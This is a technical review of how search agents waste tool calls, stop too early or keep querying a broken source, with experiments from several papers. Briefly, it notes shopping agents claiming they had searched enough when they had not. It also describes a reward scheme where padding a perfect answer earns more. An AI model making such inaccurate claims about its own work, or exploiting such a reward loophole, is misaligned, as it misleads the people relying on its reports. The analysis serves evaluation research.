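To see how much agents could gain from better retrieval, the researchers gave GPT-4o all the evidence documents and no search tool. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. This test changed both the documents and the model reading them, so better searching alone might gain less than 28 points.

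The paper also suggests that cleaning up the format of answers would fix up to a fifth of some agents' errors. That seems optimistic, because the paper counts a wrong answer as a format error if its spelling is at least 60% similar to the reference. By that measure, answering "1985" instead of "1984" would be a format error, since the two are 75% similar.

A smaller test on the open web gave similar results. Four of the agents answered 200 BrowseComp questions using a commercial search service. Live pages have no relevance labels, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough facts. Accuracy again correlated strongly with this judgment (r = 0.99) but only weakly with the number of calls (r = 0.12). GLM 5.1 answered 64.0% of questions correctly with about 65 calls per question, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 61.5% correctly with 81. Four agents are too few to rule out a link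 between calls and accuracy, and nobody checked the language model's judgments against human labels. Still, the main result doesn't seem to depend on having a fixed collection.

### Training an agent to search less

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, tried to train a model not to search needlessly. The model attempts each question four times without search and four times with it. A question counts as not needing search if at least two attempts without it are right, and as needing search if none of those is right but at least one attempt with search is. Any other question counts as undetermined.

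The reward for an attempt is F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the words of the answer match the reference. A perfect answer also pays a penalty that depends on *N*, its number of searches:

- 0.05 · *N* if the question doesn't need a search
- 0.05 · max(0, *N* − *N*ₘᵢₙ) if it does, where *N*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest searches in any correct attempt
- nothing if the question is undetermined

Suppose a question needs a search and the correct attempts used two, three and five searches. Their rewards are 1, 0.95 and 0.85. Wrong answers aren't penalized for extra searches, so the agent can't gain by giving up early. However, almost perfect answers aren't penalized either, so a worse answer can earn more than a perfect one. On a question that needs no search, a perfect two-word answer after five searches earns 0.75. Adding one unneeded word lowers its F1 to 0.8 but removes the penalty, so it earns 0.8.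 *N*ₘᵢₙ may also come from a lucky guess, in which case the agent is penalized for checking its answer.

The agent first trains on accuracy alone, and the penalty starts only when accuracy stops improving. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 45.8% accuracy, compared with 40.9% when the penalty applied from the start.

Tang and colleagues report two measures of waste. The question-level ratio is the share of questions answerable from memory on which the agent searched anyway. The step-level ratio is the share of searches for which the model's own answer to the query agreed with the retrieved documents. The table gives averages over seven question sets for Qwen2.5-7B.

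| Training | Correct (%) | Searches per question | Step-level (%) | Question-level (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying its own successful attempts | 45.7 | 1.56 | 14.8 | 52.5 |
| StepSearch, which rewards planned searches | 47.6 | 1.69 | 24.3 | 99.9 |
| HiPRAG, which rewards individual steps | 49.8 | 2.19 | 19.5 | 100.0 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 50.2 | 2.94 | 15.4 | 100.0 |
| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 6.3 | 45.9 |

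SAAS cut searches by two thirds compared with the accuracy-only reward but lost 1.5 points of accuracy on average. Accuracy fell on questions that take several steps, dropping from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, but didn't change on TriviaQA, where most questions need one lookup.

The step-level ratio suggests why. On HotpotQA, training cut the agent's searches per question from 3.02 to 0.96 and the redundant share from 12.1% to 4.1%, so redundant searches fell from 0.37 per question to 0.04. Of the roughly two searches per question that training removed, only about a third of one search was redundant by the paper's own measure. The measure also misses some repeated searches. A query that keeps returning irrelevant documents doesn't agree with the model's answer, so it never counts as redundant however often the agent repeats it.

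Ye and colleagues discourage repeats by doubling the penalty for an exact copy of an earlier call. Their reward also considers how many calls each task should need and how much of the necessary evidence the agent found. In the setting that used fewer calls, their 27-billion-parameter agent went from 10.7 calls per GAIA task to 5.2, while its success rate rose from 51.3% to 57.4%. But the 9-billion-parameter version lost accuracy on all four sets of multi-step questions, falling from 75.8% to 63.2% on one of them. In its GAIA runs, more than half of the reduction in calls came from runs that had previously used all 20 allowed calls, almost always without a correct answer; a task that needs two lookups has no such excess to cut.

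### The same query 254 times

Funnel, a marketing data company, has an internal agent that answers questions using its databases, customer conversations and a graph of company knowledge. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) describes a test that randomly assigned the agent's tasks to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM responded more than twice as fast per model call, but it took 14% longer overall and made 19 tool calls per task, compared with Claude's 11. GLM executed the same SQL query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another.

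All of those calls succeeded. In one of the two runs, the agent repeated the query to get more rows, but the tool only ever showed a preview of 20. The model had no indication that repeating the query couldn't produce the rest.

A clearer result could prevent this. Suppose the kettle agent queries last year's sales by product and gets 20 rows. If the tool adds "rows 1–20 of 140; use OFFSET 20 for the next rows, or SUM for totals", the message shows that the result is incomplete and gives the model two ways to continue. If the tool returns the 20 rows with only a success message, the model may treat the list as complete, which is worse than repeating the query because the error is easy to miss. Catovic recommends labeling previews, explaining how to get further pages, and stating what a successful response means, but the post gives no before-and-after figures for such changes. Claude coped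 with most of the same flaws, so the problem also depended on the model.

### Detecting duplicates

The harness can also look for repeats itself. A basic version keeps a log of calls:

```
key = tool name + normalized arguments + version of the source
if the log has a successful call with this key:
    return the stored result, marked "same as step 4"
otherwise:
    run the call and log the result
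```

Normalizing removes differences that don't matter, such as spacing. The version could be the date of the sales database's last update. The open web has no version to check, so the harness should run the search again or let stored results expire quickly.

Blocking repeated calls saves tool calls but may not change what the model does. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that returned the earlier result with a warning. Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It took about as many steps, solved about as many tasks and used slightly more tokens, because it still wrote out every blocked call. Instructions also had little effect. When Stojanovska and colleagues told agents not to issue equivalent queries, the share of repeats went from 19.4% to 17.7% for a Qwen3 model and from 4.4% to 6.6% for GPT-5.

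If the warning doesn't work, the harness needs to do something more, such as end the run or require a different action. OpenHands, a platform for software agents, flags an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. That rule would have flagged Funnel's agent if its repeats were consecutive.

Chen and colleagues had more success with training. Each time the agent looped, they found its first action that broke the loop and trained the model to prefer it. On CodeGym, the share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the average number of steps fell from 15 to 4.7, while the success rate stayed about the same. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version trained on more varied tasks cut the share of questions with a loop from 22.4% to 1.2%. Accuracy did not change; an agent that breaks a loop still has to find a better query.

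Detecting paraphrased calls requires comparing their results. Ye and colleagues flag a call when it uses the same tool as an earlier one, at least 80% of the words in the arguments overlap, and at least 90% of the words in the result overlap. Their judge model classified 99.8% of the flagged calls as removable. The harness can apply this rule only after a call has run, so it can't prevent that call, but it can replace the duplicate text in the context with a note that the results are the same as before.

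### When blocking does harm

Blocking a repeated call is harmful when the model needs the result again. Chen and colleagues' harness summarized earlier steps to keep the context short, which raised the share of tasks with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 21.3% to 34.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a separate test, deleting the record of Qwen3-8B's latest call raised the chance of an immediate repeat from 3.3% to 48.8%. Refusing the repeated call in such cases, without returning the stored result, would leave the agent without the fact it was looking for.

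An agent should be allowed to retry a call that timed out, but persisting with a broken source is also a failure. Training can also discourage sensible repeats. Chen and colleagues identified points where the same call had already returned different results, so trying it again was reasonable. At these points, the untrained model repeated the call 51.7% of the time, and the trained model 36.1%.

Calls that change something need the most care. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines agents that resume work after an error and points out that identical calls can be separate operations. Adding a kettle to a shopping cart twice may be a mistake, or the customer may want two. The arguments are the same in both cases, so a harness that compares only the text of the calls can't distinguish them. It is safer to limit automatic blocking to read-only tools and to give each intended write its own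 identifier.

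## Stopping too early

A redundant call wastes money, but an agent that stops searching too soon can give the user an answer that nothing supports. An agent stops prematurely if it answers when all three of these conditions hold:

- The evidence in the trajectory doesn't support the answer.
- The agent has budget left.
- At least one available source could be expected to supply the missing support.

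None of these conditions depends on whether the answer is right, as some cases from the kettle agent show.

| What the agent does | Answer | Premature? |
|---|---|---|
| Finds Norvik's two prices but no recall date, and guesses that the increase came after the recall | Right | Yes, a web search could have found the date |
| Answers from memory that a kilowatt is 1,000 watts | Right | No, the question needed no evidence |
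| Gives a sales tax rate from memory when the user needs a source | Right | Yes, it has no source to cite |
| Reads every Norvik contract and reports no increase, because nobody filed the June amendment | Wrong | No, further searching couldn't have found it |

A benchmark that scores only final answers would reward the guess in the first row and penalize the thorough search in the last. An agent that has all the evidence but misreads it hasn't stopped too early either, because more searching wouldn't help.

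### When another call is worth making

The general rule is to continue while the expected gain from another call exceeds its cost. Let *U*(*H*) be the expected value of the best answer the agent could give from trajectory *H*, and let *c* be the cost of the call. The agent should make the call if

E[*U*(*H*ₜ₊₁) | *H*ₜ] − *U*(*H*ₜ) > *c*

The rule for checking a tax rate, *q* · *r* · *L* > *c*, is the special case in which a call either corrects a wrong answer or leaves the answer unchanged. The same rule applies when the kettle agent has both prices but no recall date. If the agent's guess about the order of events has a 40% chance of being wrong, a web search has an 80% chance of settling it, and a wrong answer costs €50, the search is worth €16.

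The rule fails if the agent looks only one call ahead. The first database query returns "K40", which doesn't make a guess about Norvik's prices any more likely to be right. Judged alone, the query uses a call and gains nothing. It is useful only because it makes later calls possible, so the agent has to compare stopping now with the best sequence of further calls.

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) discounts the reward at each step instead of subtracting a penalty. The reward for answering at step *t* is γᵗ · *r*, where *r* is the quality of the answer and γ is at most 1. The right stopping point therefore depends on how heavily the developer penalizes delay. Suppose an agent would be right 60% of the time at step 5 and 80% of the time at step 8. With γ = 0.95, the expected rewards are 0.46 and 0.53, so it should continue to step 8. With γ = 0.9, they are 0.35 and 0.34, so it should stop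 at step 5.

An agent can't compute either side of the rule directly. To estimate the gain, it needs the probability that its current answer is wrong, but Liu and colleagues cite several tests in which models predicted their own success poorly, even on single questions. It also needs to know how useful unseen documents would be, which depends on the source's contents and on queries it hasn't written yet.

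The downsides of another search are uncertain too. A search may have a list price, but the model must also reread the result at every later step, which adds to the expense, and an irrelevant result may mislead it. The number of later steps is unknown in advance, and often only the user knows how serious a wrong answer would be. In practice, agents rely on substitutes for this information, such as a confidence score or a judgment that they have searched enough.

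### How often agents answer without enough evidence

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, introduced SeekBench, a benchmark of how search agents handle evidence. According to an appendix, agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories, but the paper's tables give much lower rates.

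| Agent | Answered without ever reaching good evidence (%) | Reached good evidence but gave no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen2.5-7B | 63.1 | 3.0 |
| Base model with worked examples | 51.1 | 2.4 |
| Trained agents, combined | 35.3 | 8.5 |
| DeepResearcher, the highest of the four trained agents | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Search-R1, the lowest | 22.6 | 18.7 |

The appendix figure may be a share of some smaller group, such as the trajectories that never reached good evidence, but the paper doesn't explain it. The 35.3% figure is safer to use because the paper defines what was counted. Using it also changes the conclusion, because by this measure training made premature answers less common.

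Both figures depend on how Shao and colleagues judged sufficiency. They used GPT-4.1-mini to label each search result, and counted evidence as "good" only if it was both sufficient and clear. The model received the search query and its results but not the user's question. If the kettle agent searches for "K40 supplier" and finds Norvik, the result counts as sufficient, although the agent still has no prices. Conversely, a query for both of Norvik's prices that returns only one counts as insufficient, even if an earlier search found the other. The labels measure whether a search answered its own query, which is only loosely related to whether the agent was ready to stop.

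The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without it. Part of that gap arises because Shao and colleagues removed questions that agents could answer without searching, which excluded many correct answers that agents would have given from memory.

In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) judged whether an agent had enough evidence to answer the whole question. They listed the facts each question requires and trained a small model to check whether the retrieved sentences supported each one. An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B stopped with at least one fact still unsupported on 51% of HotpotQA questions, and on 64% and 79% of questions in two similar datasets, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The checker can miss support, so the true rates may be lower. Both papers tested only small, old models.

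### Learning to stop on the wrong cue

Training can teach a model to stop for superficial reasons. In the medical experiments in *CaRT*, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether to end the questions and let another model make the diagnosis. After ordinary fine-tuning on labeled examples, the 3-billion-parameter model became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said.

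The direct evidence for this is only a plot of three conversations. But on unfamiliar skin conditions, the same model also did worse than a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions. We would expect this if the model had learned little about what makes the information sufficient.

*CaRT* is a training method meant to remove such cues:

1. Find a point in a conversation where one question and its answer sharply raise the chance of a correct diagnosis, by at least 50%.
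2. Replace that exchange with another one that leaves the chance below 30%.
3. Label the original "stop" and the altered version "continue".
4. Have GPT-4o write an explanation for each label, and train the model on the explanations and labels.

The two conversations are equally long and differ only in the last exchange, so the model can't tell them apart by length. For the kettle agent, one could end with the regulator's K40 notice and the other with a notice about another company's kettle, and an agent that counts calls would treat them alike.

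Training on the pairs helped, but adding the explanations had mixed effects. On a test with 102 original and altered conversations, the untrained model made the right decision 56.7% of the time. Training on the pairs alone raised this to 84.9%, while training on the pairs with explanations raised it only to 66.3%. However, Liu and colleagues report that the explanations improved stopping in complete conversations. They suggest that the model trained without explanations had overfitted to familiar kinds of examples, but they tested this on only about 30 held-out conversations. The method also improved results on math problems. Neither setting involves a search engine, so the finding about length is a reason to test search agents for the same habit, but it doesn't show whether they have it.

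### Settling for an early acceptable option

Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested shopping agents in simulated online stores. In each task, exactly one product meets all the user's requirements and is best on every stated preference. The five hardest tasks each have 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol, set to a high level of reasoning, bought the best product in 90% of runs when the store didn't promote anything. When the store promoted other products, the model stopped on page 1 in all 50 runs and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best.

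These runs fit the definition of premature stopping. No run reached the 250-step limit, and the store's filters and sorting still worked. The model was also capable of a longer search. The best product wasn't on the first page in the neutral store either, so the successful runs there must have gone past the first page or used the filters.

In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, it opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. The agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so such a statement is a poor signal that a search is complete.

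How much of this applies to research depends on the question. One reliable document can establish when the regulator recalled the K40, so an agent can sensibly stop there. But asking which supplier charges the least for kettles is like the shopping tasks, because a low price in one contract doesn't rule out a lower one in another. The same problem arises with questions about the first, the only or every case of something, and with claims that something never happened. An agent that stops at the first plausible page may get these wrong even if everything on the page is true. The order of results matters here too, because whoever ranks them determines which plausible page comes first.

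Li and colleagues didn't test research tasks, and they switched on eight kinds of promotion at once, so their 50 failures came from a stress test. But agents also stop early without any promotion. In *DOGBENCH*, Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to update a product's documentation after a code change. In 30.1% of 1,267 submissions, the agent edited the first plausible page and left other affected pages out of date. In 33.1%, it missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead.

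### Checking the evidence before accepting an answer

Telling an agent to be thorough helped little in the shopping tests. Li and colleagues tried several remedies on the hardest tasks, with 15 runs each.

| Remedy | Bought the best product (%) |
|---|---|
| Instructions to search broadly and verify before buying | 13.3 |
| A written specification of what the user asked for | 6.7 |
| A verification tool | 66.7 |
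| Specification and verification tool together | 80.0 |

To use the verification tool, the agent has to explain why its search is complete, based on what it has seen, and check whether a missing fact could change its choice. The instructions covered much the same points and made runs about 2.2 times as long, compared with 2.6 times for the full remedy, so longer runs alone don't explain the difference. The remedy also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B bought the best product only 4.2% of the time with the remedy, even on an easier set of tasks.

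The shopping agent still judged its own search, but HALT uses a separate model, a trained checker, to do this. Before searching begins, a language model lists the claims that the evidence must support. After each search, the checker compares every claim with every new sentence, and searching stops once each claim has a match.

Roh and Han first used this check to cut unnecessary searches and then tested it on premature stopping. They took the 511 HotpotQA questions on which the 7-billion-parameter agent had stopped before finding full support for its answer, and made it continue until every claim had a match or it had searched for eight rounds. Exact match rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. Making the agent always use all eight rounds gave 31.1%, so nearly all of the gain came from searching longer. Compared with always using eight rounds, the check added about six correct answers and saved some searches.

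This test favored the check because every question came with a small set of paragraphs that included the evidence. When a 3-billion-parameter agent had to search all of Wikipedia, every claim had a match for only 6.4% of questions. The agent was right on 39.1% of those, compared with 10.9% overall, so passing the check indicated a better answer. But a harness that required a pass would have used the whole budget on the other 93.6%.

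The list of claims is also a weak point because the model writes it before the first search, when it can't know that the kettle question is about Norvik or that the recall was in March. The claims can only be general, such as "a contract names the supplier", which makes them harder to match to a sentence.

*Harness-Search* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) doesn't fix the list in advance. When the agent proposes to stop, an auditor tries to write an answer from the evidence the agent has kept. If something is missing or the pieces don't fit together, the auditor rejects the proposal and names the gap, and the agent has to change direction. In the main test, the auditor was another copy of the agent's model, GPT-OSS-20B.

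On BrowseComp-Plus, removing the auditor lowered evidence recall from 57.8% to 52.1%. The full system's recall ranged from 55.0% to 61.5% across three runs with different random seeds, so the auditor probably helps, but how much is uncertain.

Most rejections didn't lead to new evidence. In 1,277 cases, the agent had already retrieved every document that directly supported the answer. Some of those rejections may still have been correct, because the auditor saw only the documents the agent had kept. In the other 1,667 cases, at least one such document was missing, and further searching found a missing one in only 347.

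A harness also needs a rule for what happens if the check never passes. In *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, Dong, Lin and Ding (2026) have the model abstain if important gaps remain at the limit. For the kettle agent, a partial answer would be more useful. It could say that Norvik raised its price in June but that the search didn't find the recall date.

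### Tying each claim to recorded evidence

An auditor that is itself a language model can accept a plausible answer for the same reasons the agent did. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, gives the decision to ordinary code. Under Evidence-Carrying Termination, the agent may finish only if it submits a certificate that ties each part of its answer to a recorded tool result. For the kettle question, the certificate might look like this:

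| Required item | Value | Recorded result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price before the recall | €14.20 | January price list | None |
| Price after the recall | €15.60 | June amendment | None |
| Recall date | 12 March | Regulator's notice | None |
| Increase | €1.40 | Both price documents | Subtraction |

The code checks that no required item is missing and that each cited result exists, came from a successful call and covers the right entity and dates. It then repeats the calculations. If any check fails, the code returns the reason to the agent, which has to continue. A certificate that cited another supplier's price list or gave the increase as €1.60 would fail.

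Liu first tested this on synthetic tasks, such as lookups and totals over generated data. For each of 36 tasks, Liu introduced eight faults, including a missing item, a result for the wrong entity and a value changed after retrieval. That gave 288 situations in which the agent shouldn't finish. Evidence-Carrying Termination let the agent finish in none of them, while the main comparison method, a termination check from an existing agent, let it finish in 252.

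The contrast overstates the advantage. The comparison method used only simple rules and no language model. It approved all 36 tasks for seven of the eight faults, so it was barely checking anything. A language model that read the full record did much better, with 56 wrong approvals, but it refused to let the agent finish 18 of the 36 tasks that were complete. The paper acknowledges that Liu designed the faults to match the checks. The zero therefore shows that the code catches the errors it was written to catch, but it is weak evidence about errors nobody anticipated.

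In a second experiment, agents could respond to a rejection by making more calls. For each method, 66 runs started with complete evidence and 66 started with a gap in the evidence.

| Method | Unsupported answers, from 66 starts with a gap | Supported answers, from all 132 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 |
| Existing agent's full stopping procedure | 40 | 92 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 |

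With Evidence-Carrying Termination, 35 of the 132 runs ended without a supported answer. It accepted all 66 runs that started with complete evidence, so these failures must have come from the runs that started with a gap, more than half of which it left unfinished. The existing procedure failed slightly more often, in 40 runs, and each time gave the user an unsupported answer. Agents had only three extra tool calls, and more might have let more of them finish. Compared with the existing procedure, the certificates added about 0.9 decision steps and 4,700 tokens per run.

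The method depends on someone listing the required items correctly in advance. A list that omitted the recall date would let the kettle agent finish without it, and a list meant to support the claim that one supplier is the cheapest would have to require prices from all of them. Writing the list in advance is practical for a report with fixed fields, but an open research question has no such list. If a language model writes the list, as in HALT, the check again depends on the judgment that the code was meant to replace.

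Even a perfect certificate shows only that the record supports the answer. If the January price list in the contract store is an unsigned draft, or the regulator's notice has the wrong date, the answer can be false even when every check passes.

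## Staying with a source that has failed

Suppose the index behind the kettle agent's contract store breaks, and every search returns clauses from unrelated contracts without an error. The agent searches for "Norvik price list", "K40 purchase price" and "Norvik amendment", and gets clauses about office cleaning and van leases. Each query is new, so a check for repeated calls wouldn't flag any of them.

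An agent stays with a failed source if it keeps calling that source after the results so far have made another available action a better choice. The agent might do better to call a different source, ask the user a question, or answer and say what is missing.

### From one useless result to five

One useless result is weak evidence of a broken source, because working sources return useless results too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the store is broken, a working store returns a useless result half the time, and a broken one always does. After *k* useless results in a row, Bayes' rule gives

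P(broken) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 · 0.5ᵏ)

| Useless results in a row | Probability that the store is broken | Chance that the next result is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

After one useless result, another search is almost as likely to help as it was at the start, but after five useless results the chance is about one in nine.

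The formula multiplies by 0.5 once per result, which assumes that a working store's results are independent of each other. Reworded queries break this assumption. If the contracts list the K40 only under Norvik's part number, every search for "K40" will fail even in a working store, and five such failures are hardly more evidence than one. A search for something the agent knows is in the store is a much better test. If a working store would return it 95% of the time, a single failure raises the probability that the store is broken from 0.10 to 0.69.

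The result also depends on how often a working source returns nothing useful. On BrowseComp-Plus, more than three quarters of searches found no new evidence document, although the index worked. If a working source returns useless results 80% of the time, five useless results in a row raise the probability that the source has failed to only 0.25, and it takes 16 to pass 0.78.

The statistician Abraham Wald published a general method for such decisions in 1945. His sequential test computes how much more likely the observations are under one hypothesis than under the other, and stops when that ratio crosses a limit set by the tolerated error rates. In the example, each useless result is twice as likely from a broken store, so *k* of them give a ratio of 2ᵏ. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the upper limit is 0.95/0.05 = 19. Four useless results give 16 and five give 32, so the test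 classifies the store as broken after the fifth. A useful result shows that the store was working at that moment, so the count of consecutive useless results should restart from zero.

### Judging a source useless and calling it again

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stop in this way. They ran ReAct agents on HotpotQA questions with a budget of eight actions. Each question had its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. To simulate a failure, the harness replaced a result with a paragraph from another question's collection. The source failed throughout in some runs and never in others. In the rest, it recovered after one, two or three results, or began to fail at the third. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always leaving early or by never leaving.

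The researchers recorded the agent's judgments, beliefs and actions separately. After each result, they asked the model whether the result was useful or useless, using a copy of the conversation so the question couldn't affect the run. On another copy, they asked it to estimate its chance of success if it kept searching and if it answered immediately. Then they recorded what the agent did.

Models correctly called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. When a paragraph with the necessary facts first appeared, most models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

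The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions (Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292, Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284). Otherwise they nearly always searched until the budget ran out. Qwen2.5-7B is one of the five, but its main fault was stopping too early. It answered more than half of the questions where the source was failing, typically after a single useless result, and only its remaining runs reached five.

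Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse when it stayed with a failed source. When the harness forced it to answer after five results were judged useless, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. When allowed to continue, it answered only one of the 284. The three smallest models were right 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at that point and at most 7% if they continued. The early answers came from memory, which works for questions about Wikipedia. The kettle agent has no memory of Norvik's prices, so a forced guess would not help it. It would need another source or the user's help.

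Mistaken estimates don't explain the behavior either. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it kept searching, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favored answering. These agents didn't act on information they had, like the models that identified a need for a tool but didn't call one.

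### Comparing runs at the same step

An agent that stops late may seem to be responding to a long run of useless results when it is responding only to how many steps it has taken. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions made at the same step.

Suppose an agent has received four results. In some runs it judged all four useless, and in others it judged the second useful and the rest useless. The same number of steps has passed and the latest result is useless in both cases, but the current run of useless results is longer in the first. If the agent answers at this point in 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, the time-matched contrast is

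Δ = 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30

Δ is 0 for an agent that always answers at a fixed step or waits for the deadline. It is positive when the agent stops and answers more often after a run of useless results, and negative when it does so more often after finding something useful, which can be sensible. Zhang and colleagues combined these comparisons over decisions made after three to six results.

| What the researchers changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
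|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Visible count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not tested |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

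A negative Δ does not necessarily mean that the models are failing, so the researchers also estimated the effect of each further useless judgment while accounting for earlier useful results. Each one lowered the three smallest models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points, so the models didn't become more likely to stop as the evidence against the source grew. Under the enforced rule, each one raised that chance by 15 to 17 points.

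### What the prompts changed

Being allowed to answer from memory hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped querying the source earlier, but without good reason. When the source was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of the questions before seeing any real result.

The budget prompt stated that the agent had eight actions and that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and the harness added a countdown. The three smallest models then answered more often, but mostly on the last action. When the budget doubled to 16 actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and got no more answers right. Qwen3-32B usually answered earlier, around the sixth action, but Δ was zero, and doubling the budget raised its calls by 46% with no gain.

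*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) is more favorable to stated budgets. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, running a standard ReAct loop, made about 14 searches whether its budget was 30 or 100, and that agents did better when they took their budget into account. This is compatible with the results of Zhang and colleagues, who also found higher success with a stated budget. A budget can get an agent to answer in time without helping it notice that a source has failed. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) reports that a larger budget doesn't guarantee better answers.

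When instructed in the prompt to answer after five useless results in a row, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B complied to some extent, while the other two models often answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. This suggests that not knowing when to stop doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior.

In the call-penalty condition, the prompt offered one point for a correct answer and deducted 0.05 per call. The small models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question that had a failing source, regardless of its evidence, and its overall success rose from 51.8% to 66.3%. That beat the 61.1% it reached with the enforced rule, so evidence-based stopping wasn't necessary for a high score. The comparison favored the penalty prompt, though, because only its runs had fixes for badly formatted replies. The earlier runs lost 4% to 5% of their attempts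 to formatting errors and cut-off text.

One experiment tested whether the agents had lost count. The harness wrote each judgment and the current count into the context and asked the model to weigh continuing against answering. Δ stayed negative for all three models tested. Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, but only because it stopped early more or less indiscriminately.

### A second source to switch to

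The test closest to the kettle agent's situation added a backup search over an intact copy of the same paragraphs. The prompt described the backup as slower and more expensive, and recommended it when the main search wasn't useful. Except in the last column, the table covers runs in which the main search failed throughout.

| Model | Switched by the fourth action (%) | Correct (%) | Correct if the harness disabled the failed search (%) | Correct with a working main search (%) |
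|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 5.0 | 22.3 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 | 36.7 | 47.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 | 59.7 | 60.3 | 67.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B's success rate fell by nine tenths, although one more call would have reached a working copy of the source. Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result, and its success rate fell only a little. Switching early was reasonable because trying a backup does much less harm than giving up on the search. The kettle agent can likewise switch sources early and apply the stricter test only when deciding whether to stop looking.

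Disabling the main search after it was judged useless five times helped the models that were slow to stop using it. It couldn't fully restore their success because they had already used five of their eight actions.

### A rule that the harness enforces

The enforced rule takes the decision away from the model:

```
after each result from the source:
    if the model judges it useless: run = run + 1
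    otherwise: run = 0
    if run = 5: allow only a final answer
```

The Δ in the last row of the earlier table is positive by construction. The success rates are the informative results, and the next table shows their averages over the six failure patterns.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.2 | 26.3 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
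| Stated budget | 32.8 | 31.2 | 46.4 | 58.1 |
| Enforced rule | 23.7 | 32.8 | 47.4 | 57.2 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | 37.5 | 33.7 | 47.8 | 57.8 |

The rule improved every model, but a stated budget did about as well for three of them and much better for Qwen2.5-7B. The rule's advantage is that it leads to fewer calls. With 16 actions available and a source that never recovered, Llama-3.1-8B made 14.4 calls with the stated budget and 5.2 with the rule.

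Some of the gain came from forcing the agents to answer. Zhang and colleagues applied the same rule to random signals that marked results "useless" as often as the model did. This produced about three quarters of the improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, so the accuracy of that model's judgments added little, but only about a fifth for Qwen3-8B. A simple program that counted words shared by the question and the result worked about as well as the models' judgments, but the planted paragraphs came from unrelated questions and should be easy to detect by their vocabulary.

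Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. The harness can avoid most of these calls by searching the agent's thoughts for phrases that dismiss a result. With this method, success stayed within one point of what it was under the enforced rule for every model except Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote such thoughts.

The threshold of five worked for sources that recovered after at most three failures. When the source recovered after five, the rule made the agent abandon it just before the recovery, and Qwen3-8B's success fell from 41.0% to 19.7%. A developer has to set the threshold based on how the real source fails, and a service that restarts within a minute may need a pause and a retry instead.

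### Larger models, reasoning and search training

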